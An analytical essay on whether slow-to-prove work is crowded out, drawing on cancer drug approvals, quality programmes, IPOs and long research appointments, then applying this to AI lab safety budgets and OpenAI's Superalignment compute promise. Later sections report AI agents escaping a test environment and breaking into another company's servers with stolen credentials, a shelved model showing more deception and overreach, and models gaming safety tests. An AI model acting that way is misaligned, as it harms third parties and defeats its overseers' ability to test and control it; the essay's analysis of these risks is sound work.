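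Drugs that prevent cancer fit the same explanation. Of the six that the FDA had approved, four relied on surrogate outcomes. These included cervical cancer vaccines, which firms tested by counting infections with the virus that causes the disease. The other two relied mainly on publicly funded trials. No firm had developed a prevention drug with its own money and waited to show that fewer people got cancer.

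Budish and colleagues also estimated how much life patients lost because of the delay. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for blood cancers whether they killed quickly or slowly, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among those that killed quickly. If the other cancers had improved as blood cancers did, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that comes to around 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. This estimate does not measure the harm from bad decisions by firms, since faster proof that a drug works would also have helped a perfectly patient funder.

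The study can't measure how much of the distortion comes from impatience and how much from patents. Even a patient manager would avoid an 18-year trial if the patent ran out two years after the trial ended. Williams repeats in later slides, *What inventions are we missing?* (2019), that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents". Williams also told Drug Discovery News that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

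### When the early sign was wrong

Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A firm can start selling a drug if it improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the firm must then run a confirmatory trial. Cancer drugs account for most of these approvals. Common surrogates are tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, which is the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies.

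Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals for more than five years. Only 20 led to a demonstrated improvement in survival or quality of life, although the FDA gave full approval to 29. Seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. In a larger group of 48 that received full approval, 28 received it based on another surrogate measure.

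*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) covers all 392 cancer drug approvals between 2006 and early 2023, including those outside the accelerated programme. Researchers later tested 147 of the approvals based on surrogate measures for an effect on survival and found an effect in 38. Another 130 had no such test. About one in four is a low success rate for measures that are supposed to predict survival, although a trial that finds no clear gain doesn't prove that the drug is useless.

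Early approval also extended lives. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received drugs under 90 accelerated approvals and gained about 76,000 years of life in total, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain, while more than half of the patients received drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. Waiting for certainty would have avoided much of the waste but delayed the three drug uses that produced most of the gain.

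Some drugs may have done harm. The clearest case is in blood cancers, where early signs had seemed most trustworthy. PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that helps cancer cells grow. The FDA approved four of them for blood cancers based on trials without a comparison group, and all four shrank tumours or slowed the disease. OncLive's *ODAC Unanimously Votes to Recommend Randomized Data for Approval of PI3K Inhibitors* reports that six later randomised trials suggested the drugs might shorten survival, and that they had serious and sometimes fatal side effects. The FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals should be based on randomised trials.

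A randomised trial is not enough if it ends too soon. One of the four drugs, duvelisib, also won approval for a type of leukaemia in 2018 after a randomised trial showed that it delayed progression, according to CancerNetwork (2022). By then, researchers had followed patients' survival for a median of only 24 months. Targeted Oncology's *ODAC Votes Against Duvelisib for Relapsed or Refractory CLL/SLL* reports that FDA staff later pointed to worse survival in the five-year results. In slides on this class of drugs, the FDA listed among its concerns poor choice of dose and the toxicity of long treatment, which a measure of the tumour can miss.

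The rules are now stricter. Congress gave the FDA power to withdraw drugs more quickly when firms break their commitments, as Medical Xpress (2024) reports. The FDA can also require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* urges it to use this power. The FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), which was still a draft in April 2026, advises firms to plan a survival analysis as a safety check. According to Pink Sheet's *Oncology*, this applies even when survival is not the trial's main measure.

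Regulators are still open to surrogates, however. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on using the few cancer cells that remain after treatment as a surrogate in multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, according to its *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*.

### What carries over to AI labs

Much AI safety research, like a cancer prevention trial, concerns harms that have not yet appeared, so its value also takes a long time to prove. If labs respond to this delay as drug firms do, they will favour safety work on faults that users report within days over work on rare or future dangers. This prediction is about how labs divide their safety budgets, so a lab's total safety budget could look adequate even if its long-term projects were underfunded.

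A lab's return on a safety method rarely depends on how many years remain on a patent, so the pressure that expiring patents put on drug firms does not apply to AI labs. If that pressure caused most of the distortion among drug firms, the cancer study provides little evidence about impatience in AI labs.

Regulation also differs. A drug firm usually earns nothing until it has the evidence the FDA requires, whereas a lab can generally sell a model without showing that it will stay aligned for years. A lab therefore loses fewer sales when proof is slow, but it also has less reason to look for proof at all. In blood cancers, researchers had a measure, and firms that did well on it were rewarded with permission to sell. A new safety test might not attract any extra research unless a regulator, a customer or the lab's own board attached a similar reward to it.

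### A surrogate endpoint for alignment

One candidate is how often a model misbehaves in staged tests. Another is an audit in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and a second team tries to find it. Researchers could also check whether an interpretability tool detects statements they already know to be false. All three could give results in days or weeks, soon enough to guide the next budget. An advantage of the audit is that the first team knows the right answer, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

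Any of these measures could mislead, as prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, might. PSA levels tend to rise with the extent of prostate cancer but do not drive the disease, so a drug could lower them without helping the patient. Similarly, a lab could train a model to avoid the answers that a test counts as dangerous without removing the underlying tendency. Unlike a tumour, the model might even detect the test and behave well only during it. Other safety benchmarks may mostly track general capability, so scaling alone would improve their scores.

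The PI3K drugs suggest a worse possibility, that a method could improve the measured behaviour but cause harm elsewhere. For example, training against visible deception might teach a model to deceive in ways that are harder to see. A second benchmark of the same kind might also miss this, just as evidence that a drug both shrinks tumours and slows their growth doesn't show that patients live longer.

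Even a flawed measure can be useful if people know how flawed it is. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 5 percent of safety projects would succeed, and that 90 percent of those pass an early test, along with 20 percent of the rest. A project that passes then has a 19 percent chance of success, almost four times the original chance, though four out of five projects that pass still fail. If teams learn to design projects for the test and 60 percent of the bad ones pass, a pass raises the chance of success only to about 7 percent, and the lab learns little from a return it can measure.

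Cancer researchers can estimate such error rates because they can compare surrogates with the survival of thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Labs could instead check whether their tests predict lesser failures in ordinary use, and repeat the checks on each more capable model. But a test that predicts common, minor failures well could still fail to predict rare, severe ones.

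Someone also has to pay to validate a surrogate. Blood pressure and cholesterol became accepted surrogates in heart disease after the Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that followed people for decades. Budish and colleagues note that a firm would have had little reason to fund the study, because most of the benefit would have gone to other firms. The same spillover would discourage a lab from spending years validating a test of alignment.

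## What happens to exploratory research when evaluation tightens or loosens

The cancer study compares diseases by how long it takes to show that a treatment works. A more direct way to look for crowding out is to follow organisations or scientists when the way their work is judged changes. Researchers have done this for manufacturers that adopted quality programmes, companies that listed on the stock market, and biologists who won long appointments instead of short grants. None of these changes were randomly assigned, so those who changed may already have differed from the rest.

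### Quality programmes in photography and paint

Process management programmes are meant to make a firm's work more uniform, measure the results and remove waste. Six Sigma, one of the best known, aims to cut defects to about three per million. ISO 9000, a standard dating from 1987, requires a firm to document its procedures and follow them, and an outside registrar checks that it does. Firms first used these programmes in manufacturing and later extended them to many other departments.

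*Process management and technological innovation* (2002), by Mary Benner and Michael Tushman, examines whether these programmes change what a firm invents. Benner and Tushman tracked the ISO 9000 certificates and patents of paint and photography firms from 1980 to 1999. Benner told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that they had chosen two very different industries. Photography was moving from chemical film to digital technology, so its firms needed new knowledge, while paint firms mainly wanted to cut costs and use less solvent.

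They then sorted the patents by how much of the knowledge behind each one the firm had used in earlier patents. In March's terms, patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm were exploration, and patents that relied heavily on familiar knowledge were exploitation.

In both industries, more process management was associated with increases in the number and share of patents that built on familiar knowledge. In photography, the number of patents based entirely on new knowledge fell significantly as certificates increased. The effect in paint was similar but weaker. Photography firms also produced fewer patents that drew some, but less than 40 percent, of their knowledge from earlier work, and more that drew 80 percent or more. These declines suggest crowding out, whereas a larger share of familiar patents could also result from a firm adding small improvements while keeping all its exploratory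 work.

This is the nearest evidence that measurable work displaces exploratory work inside firms, but it is still a correlation. A firm may seek certification because its technology has matured and it has decided to compete on cost, and that decision could explain both the certificates and the missing patents. Certification was also available only in the later part of the period, when firms had more old patents to build on, so a fair comparison has to account for age and industry trends. And because a certificate covers a firm's procedures in general, it doesn't show that anyone began to review research projects more strictly.

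Benner, who had seen such programmes as an executive at Honeywell, told Knowledge at Wharton that when the alternative is new and distant, people "will choose the short-term, measurable goal". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measured tasks would predict the same. Benner also warned against applying process management to innovation. A firm that tries to improve its patenting may judge success by the number of patents and end up with more patents that each matter less. A lab that judged its safety research by the number of papers would run the same risk.

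### Companies that list on the stock market

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. It raises money that could pay for research, but it may also lead managers to prefer conventional projects that are easy to explain to investors.

Comparing companies before and after an IPO is misleading because companies may choose to list just after a breakthrough, when their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they stayed private (Shai Bernstein, *IPOs and Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. The data covered nearly 2,000 companies that filed between 1985 and 2003, and nearly 40,000 patents (Andrews, Stanford's business school, 2013).

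Bernstein measured the quality of a patent by how often later patents cited it, divided by the average for other patents granted in the same year and technology class. A patent with 12 citations in a class that averages 8 would score 1.5. The basic comparison is:

Y_after = α + β · IPO + γ · Y_before + other characteristics

Y_after is a company's average score in the five years after filing, and Y_before is its average in the three years before. IPO is 1 if the company listed and 0 if it withdrew, so β is the effect of listing. The other characteristics include the company's industry and filing year.

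Companies that withdraw may still differ from those that go ahead, for instance because their research has hit a problem. Bernstein therefore used the movement of the NASDAQ, a technology-heavy American share index, in the two months after each filing. Companies often withdraw if the market falls while they are selling their shares, and a fall has little to do with the quality of any one company's laboratory. Suppose a fall lowered the chance of listing by 20 percentage points and later patents in the unlucky group scored 0.1 higher. Listing itself would then account for a drop of 0.5, because the fall kept only a fifth of the group from listing. As a check, Bernstein found that market movements outside this window, when they could no longer affect the decision to list, had no effect on later patents.

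Going public reduced the quality of a company's own patents by about 40 percent but did not change their number. This fits a shift towards safer projects better than a general decline in research. Andrews reports that inventors were about 18 percent more likely to leave companies that went public, and that the patents of those who stayed fell in quality by 48 percent. Companies that went public also hired new inventors and bought other companies. Almost a third of their patents in the five years after the IPO came from acquisitions, and these were of higher quality than the ones they produced themselves.

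The 40 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. A draft with the same title, Bernstein (2011), put the decline at about 50 percent and the acquired share at just over a fifth. The figure also might not apply to companies that were determined to list, because the method measures the effect on companies whose decision to list depended on the market.

Besides changing how a company is evaluated, an IPO makes some inventors rich, dilutes their stake in whatever they invent next, and gives the company money to bring existing products to market. To look for the effect of evaluation, Bernstein compared companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, and so had more protection from investors, with companies that had a separate chair. Quality fell less and fewer inventors left where the chief executive held both posts. This suggests that managers' fear for their careers was part of the cause,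 though Bernstein could not rule out weaker incentives for the inventors. *Going Public* (2015), an article in a marketing journal, also predicts that listed firms will innovate more but produce fewer breakthroughs, because of short-term incentives and disclosure rules.

Anthropic's planned listing would put similar pressures on a frontier lab. But a listed lab that cut back exploratory safety research could replace some of it by buying methods from outside, if someone outside had enough compute to develop them.

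### Owners who look past a bad year

Outside scrutiny does not always discourage research. In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) studied 803 listed American companies between 1991 and 1999. They examined ownership by institutions such as pension funds, which critics often accuse of short-termism. Companies with 10 percentage points more institutional ownership had about 7 percent more patents, weighted by citations. Most of this difference remained after adjusting for research spending, so these companies seemed to get more from the same budget.

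Aghion and colleagues tested whether institutions simply pick innovative companies by using membership of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Fund managers tend to buy shares in the index because investors compare their results with it, and institutions owned about 9 percentage points more of companies in the index than of otherwise similar ones. When the researchers used only the differences in ownership linked to index membership, the estimated effect on patents was larger. But joining the index could affect a company in other ways, so the test isn't conclusive.

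There are two possible reasons why institutional owners might help innovation. One is that managers are lazy and large owners force them to innovate. The other is that managers avoid innovation because a failure could get them fired even if it was only due to bad luck, and a well-informed owner protects them from this.

An example with invented numbers shows how the protection works in the model. A manager is equally likely to be able, and worth 1 to an employer, or less able, and worth 0. Nobody, including the manager, knows which. An able manager's innovation succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a less able manager's succeeds 16 percent of the time. A manager who fails has to move to another industry, where expected pay is 0.4 after the cost of moving.

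| | Expected later pay |
|---|---|
| Does not innovate | 0.50 |
| Innovates, judged only by the result | 0.61 |
| Innovates, judged by an owner who learns the manager's ability | 0.70 |

Innovation also takes effort from the manager. A manager judged only by results will put in up to 0.11, and one with an informed owner up to 0.20. If fiercer competition cuts the two success rates to 60 and 12 percent, the figure for the manager judged only by results falls to 0.56. The figure for the manager with an informed owner stays at 0.70, because that owner does not rely on the result. Protection is therefore most valuable in competitive industries. If laziness were the problem, owners would make less difference in those industries, since competition would already keep managers working.

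The data fit the model of protection. The link between institutional ownership and patents was strong in more competitive industries and close to zero in less competitive ones. In a smaller sample of about 250 large companies, falling profits made the board more likely to fire the chief executive, but this effect was about four-fifths smaller where institutions owned more than a quarter of the shares.

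The effect also depended on the type of owner. Funds that spread their money widely and seldom traded had no measurable effect, although they held a quarter of the shares on average. Funds with large, lasting stakes had a positive effect, but so did funds that bought and sold often, so patience alone doesn't explain the result. Aghion and colleagues suggest that an owner needs either a strong voice in the company or a credible threat to sell.

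Their findings are compatible with Bernstein's, because both studies point to managers' fear of being judged on bad results they could not prevent. For a lab, this suggests that a board able to tell a sound safety project that failed from a poor one would do more good than a board that simply asked fewer questions. That judgement is especially hard in safety research, as the earlier example of two managers with different estimates showed.

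### Rewarding success later

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out what kind of contract encourages people to try new methods. The best one tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also provides job security and prompt feedback. For executives, Manso suggests, among other things, generous severance pay and share options that they cannot cash in for years.

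An invented example in the spirit of this model shows why the timing matters. A researcher works for two periods and can use either an established method, which succeeds half the time, or a new one. The new method is equally likely to be good or worthless. If it is good, it succeeds 80 percent of the time, and if it is worthless, it never succeeds. A success with the new method therefore proves it is good, and the researcher uses it again. After a failure, the researcher goes back to the established method. The table shows how many successes the researcher can expect to receive credit for.

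| Terms of employment | Start with the established method | Start with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for every success, no dismissal | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Credit for every success, dismissal after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Credit only for success in the second period, no dismissal | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The new method fails more often at first, but it is the better choice for the employer because an early success also improves the second period. Dismissing people after an early failure makes the new method the worse choice for the researcher. The researcher has a much stronger reason to explore if credit comes only in the second period. A flat wage would also remove the penalty for exploring, but it would leave the researcher with no financial reason to work hard at either method.

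The promise is hard to keep because, after a poor first period, the employer might do better by replacing the researcher. In Manso's model, the employer should sometimes commit not to do this, because a researcher who expects dismissal will never try the new method.

### Long appointments for biologists

In 1980, the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and advised him to drop it. Capecchi put most of the grant into it anyway, knowing that his funding would end if he had no results in time. The project worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso open *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) with this story and ask how many scientists would have taken the reviewers' advice.

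To find out, they compared NIH grants with appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew after a failure. Hughes usually appointed scientists for five years and let them change direction. At renewal, a panel of eminent outsiders looked at only each scientist's five best papers and gave detailed advice. Scientists who were not renewed received another two years of funding to wind down or find other support.

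About 16 percent of Hughes investigators, as it calls its scientists, lost their appointments at the first review, and 28 percent of the rest lost theirs at the second. But their output had no detectable effect on the first decision and a clear effect on the second, which is close to what Manso's theory recommends.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended mainly on NIH grants. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from characteristics such as earlier highly cited papers, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

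| Papers published after appointment | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Cited less than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |

Both outstanding papers and failures increased, which supports the idea that investigators took more risks. If the jury had merely picked the best scientists, there would be little reason to expect more failures. Investigators also moved further from their earlier subjects, worked on newer topics and attracted citations from a wider range of journals. Reviewers gave their NIH grant applications worse scores than those of the prize winners.

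The evidence on failures is the weakest. Before adjustment, both groups averaged about 3.5 papers that did worse than all their earlier work, so the 35 percent increase depends on how the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. When they instead counted papers in the bottom quarter for citations, they found no statistically significant increase.

The investigators' gains over the prize winners appeared only after four or five years. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups' output was about the same, and the prize winners may briefly have been ahead in highly cited papers. A funder that reviewed the investigators after three years, as the NIH often did with its grants, would have seen no benefit and might reasonably have ended the programme.

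### Selection and money

Selection is the most serious problem with the Hughes study. Before their appointments, investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues left out four investigators whose records were too strong to match with anyone in the other group, along with 45 prize winners who would have had little chance of an appointment. Weighting can correct for differences on record, but not for a jury's ability to recognise, from an interview or a research plan, who is about to try something new. Runners-up would have made a better comparison, but the researchers had no information on them.

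Universities nominated candidates, so scientists who liked taking risks could not simply apply. But students could choose where to work, and adventurous ones may have joined Hughes laboratories for the freedom.

Hughes also gave its investigators generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists funded by the NIH. So the study can't show how much of the gain came from the terms rather than the money. Its evidence on the direction of the work is stronger, since extra money alone gives a scientist no obvious reason to change subjects.

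Azoulay and colleagues also mention two studies of companies, a setting closer to an AI lab. Companies that gave their heads of research more deferred pay had patents that were cited more often, while short-term incentives showed no such link. Start-ups whose investors tolerated failure were more innovative. Both findings are correlations, and innovative companies may attract tolerant investors or offer deferred pay for other reasons.

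### What a lab could copy

A lab could appoint some safety researchers for long terms and review them rarely. Five years may be too long in a field where models change every few months, but the term has to be long enough for an exploratory project to show a result, and nobody has measured how long that takes in alignment or interpretability. Hughes investigators had a budget as well as a position, and the lab would likewise have to guarantee its researchers' compute, because neither a long contract nor a separate safety team would protect it.

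A lab can review researchers less often without giving them less feedback. Hughes investigators met every year to criticise one another's work, and no funding depended on those meetings. A lab could hold similar meetings with outside experts. At renewal, it could ask for a researcher's few best results instead of a full list. If it decided against renewal, it could reduce the team's compute gradually so that the team could finish what it had started.

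Such a scheme would take up a lot of expert reviewers' time, and Azoulay and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for scientists of more ordinary talent or that its feedback would stay as good if the scheme expanded. A lab in a race would also be tempted to take the compute back as soon as a rival released a better model, and researchers who expected this would choose projects with more predictable results from the start.

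Hughes lets its investigators follow a promising result wherever it leads. In an AI lab, the same freedom could easily draw researchers into making models more capable. A lab that wanted more safety research would have to set the general purpose of the work and let researchers choose their methods.

Some safety work doesn't need this freedom. Testing a model for known dangers before release is closer to quality control, where skipping a step can be harmful and uniform procedures help. In *Exploitation, exploration, and process management*, Benner and Tushman (2003) argue that process management is useful in stable conditions but incompatible with anything more than incremental innovation. They recommend managing the two kinds of work separately. For a lab, this could mean strict procedures for release tests and loose ones for developing new alignment methods.

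### What patents and citations miss

All these studies judge research by patents or papers, and mostly by how often others cite them. A citation shows that someone else found the work relevant, but not that the work reduced harm, which is the aim of safety research. Researchers might widely cite a benchmark because it is convenient, even if its scores don't predict dangerous behaviour. A lab might fix a serious flaw in its own model and tell nobody, to avoid helping attackers, and the work would receive no citations.

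Failures are also harder to interpret, because citation counts can make a useful project look like a waste. In the Hughes study, a paper with few citations counts as a flop. But a careful experiment showing that a popular safety method doesn't work could prevent a lab from relying on it, even if other researchers soon lose interest in the method and the paper.

Citations also take years to accumulate, so they could not guide a lab's next budget. Azoulay and colleagues could wait more than a decade to see how the appointments turned out. A lab that wanted to test long terms on its own staff would need to choose another measure in advance. It could, for example, randomly assign applicants of similar merit to long or short terms. Auditors could later use the methods each group developed to search for flaws planted in a model, without knowing which group had developed which method.

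## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

Nobody has yet run such an experiment inside an AI lab. The closest public case is OpenAI's 2023 promise to reserve compute for safety research that might take years to produce results. The team that expected to use this compute lasted about ten months.

### The promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that time.

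Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a lot of compute. They would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, to test whether their methods detected the worst cases. They acknowledged that they might fail. They thought the field's measures of progress were improving, but they would consider the problem solved only when their evidence convinced other researchers. A manager could not forecast when that would happen, or how much sooner it would happen with another thousand chips.

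### What the wording left open

"Secured to date" could mean only the chips OpenAI was using in July 2023, or also those it had ordered for later years. Either way, later purchases would not increase the amount promised. This was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post reported that the project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

The yearly rate was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never explained it. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year.

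The difference is large when a lab is growing quickly. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total compute then doubled every year. The table shows the share of the total that would go to superintelligence alignment under each reading.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
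| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute, then even on the most generous reading, that amount is only 2.5 percent of OpenAI's total compute by the fourth year. On the third reading, OpenAI could give the safety work almost no compute until the summer of 2026 and still keep its promise.

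OpenAI was somewhat clearer about what would count. It called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so their work on superintelligence alignment would count too. It said this work was in addition to its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. Some research falls in between, such as developing a way to monitor today's models that might also work on much more capable ones. OpenAI did not name anyone to settle such cases or check the total, and it set no date for reporting how much compute it had provided.

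### Refused requests

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

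All six sources were anonymous, and people close to a team may overestimate how many of the company's shared chips it should get. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike made much the same complaint publicly after resigning in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike also said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities.

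Sutskever had resigned earlier the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 members into the company's wider research division. The move did not necessarily end their work. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

Many safety researchers left anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 people there had once worked on the long-term risks of highly capable AI and that about 16 remained by August 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate and adds that some members of the old team were doing similar projects elsewhere in the company. The estimate comes from a critic, since Kokotajlo had resigned after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders.

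In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that figure is a share of chips, it overstates the team's share of the processing, because older chips are slower. The figure is far below the first-year share under the first two readings in the table. It would fit the third only if OpenAI planned to make up the difference later, but OpenAI dissolved the team in the first year.

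### A broader version of the promise

In a letter (US Senate, 2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Because the senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could answer yes without giving a figure.

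Kwon also wrote that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same point in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reproduces. He described the commitment as at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" and did not mention that it applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

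The 2023 announcement supports part of this account. OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, so the compute was never only for the Superalignment team. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described making current models safer as separate work. Counting all safety work towards the 20 percent makes the promise much easier to keep.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has kept even the broader promise. The four years run until July 2027, so in principle it still has time. *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record kept by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows an OpenAI page from May 2026 that described a Superalignment team and a commitment of 20 percent of "our compute". If the record is accurate, the page was still up two years after OpenAI dissolved the team.

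### Models held back in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI made large sacrifices for another kind of safety work. In July it revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

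OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, putting its largest planned run on hold, and requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. By then, OpenAI had early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this might be the first time a frontier lab has publicly slowed a model because of such concerns.

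The slowdown set OpenAI back less than leaving its chips idle would have. In the week after it restricted Astra, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The figures are broken down by model, not by purpose, so they do not show how much of the freed compute went to safety research.

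OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. Automated systems check for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it covers.

The wording of the promise determines how much of the compute used for monitoring counts toward it. In the table's example, OpenAI would have 800 units of compute in the fourth year. If it monitored a tenth of that, monitoring would use 16 units, close to the 20 a year that the most generous fixed reading requires. OpenAI could count all 16 as safety efforts under Altman's wording, but probably few of them under the 2023 wording, because most of this work protects against existing models.

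In September OpenAI went further and shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it did badly when OpenAI tested its alignment. Compared with earlier models, it showed a stronger tendency to deceive and more often went beyond its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

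That bar had risen by the time of *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI requires models with Astra's hacking abilities to meet a very high standard of alignment. The company also requires safeguards against misuse and systems that can quickly contain a model acting without authorisation. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not make such decisions.

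### Release checks and exploratory research

A lab runs release checks to decide whether a model it has built is safe enough to use or sell. These checks include alignment tests, monitoring and security. Exploratory safety research is the search for new methods, often for models that don't exist yet. The Superalignment team did mostly exploratory research, while most of the safety work OpenAI expanded in 2026 was release checks.

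A lab can therefore devote much more to safety and still give exploratory research too few resources. Release checks produce results within days or weeks, and the lab itself suffers if it skips them, for example when its agents break into another company's servers. Exploratory research takes years, and other labs share the benefit. Drug firms similarly run many quick trials in patients and very few prevention trials.

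Stricter checks can also make some research more attractive. When a failed alignment test delays a launch, managers can estimate the return on a method that fixes the problem, which is the revenue from releasing the model sooner. This rewards research that helps the next model pass much more than research on dangers that no current test can detect.

OpenAI says it is also investing heavily in alignment research and is moving safety and alignment work into its new secure systems first. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still wants to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment, which resembles the Superalignment team's original plan. Some exploratory research may therefore have survived under other names, but OpenAI has not published how much compute this research receives.

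### Three dismissals

In October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not disclosed the specific violations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes accounts from all three. Korbak said the company had objected, verbally but not in writing, to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI had cited Wang's access to an executive's email, which the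 company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when Wang asked. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about monitoring to the press and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI might use the case to justify giving outside auditors less access. An outsider can't judge who is right without knowing what information they shared and what the rules allowed.

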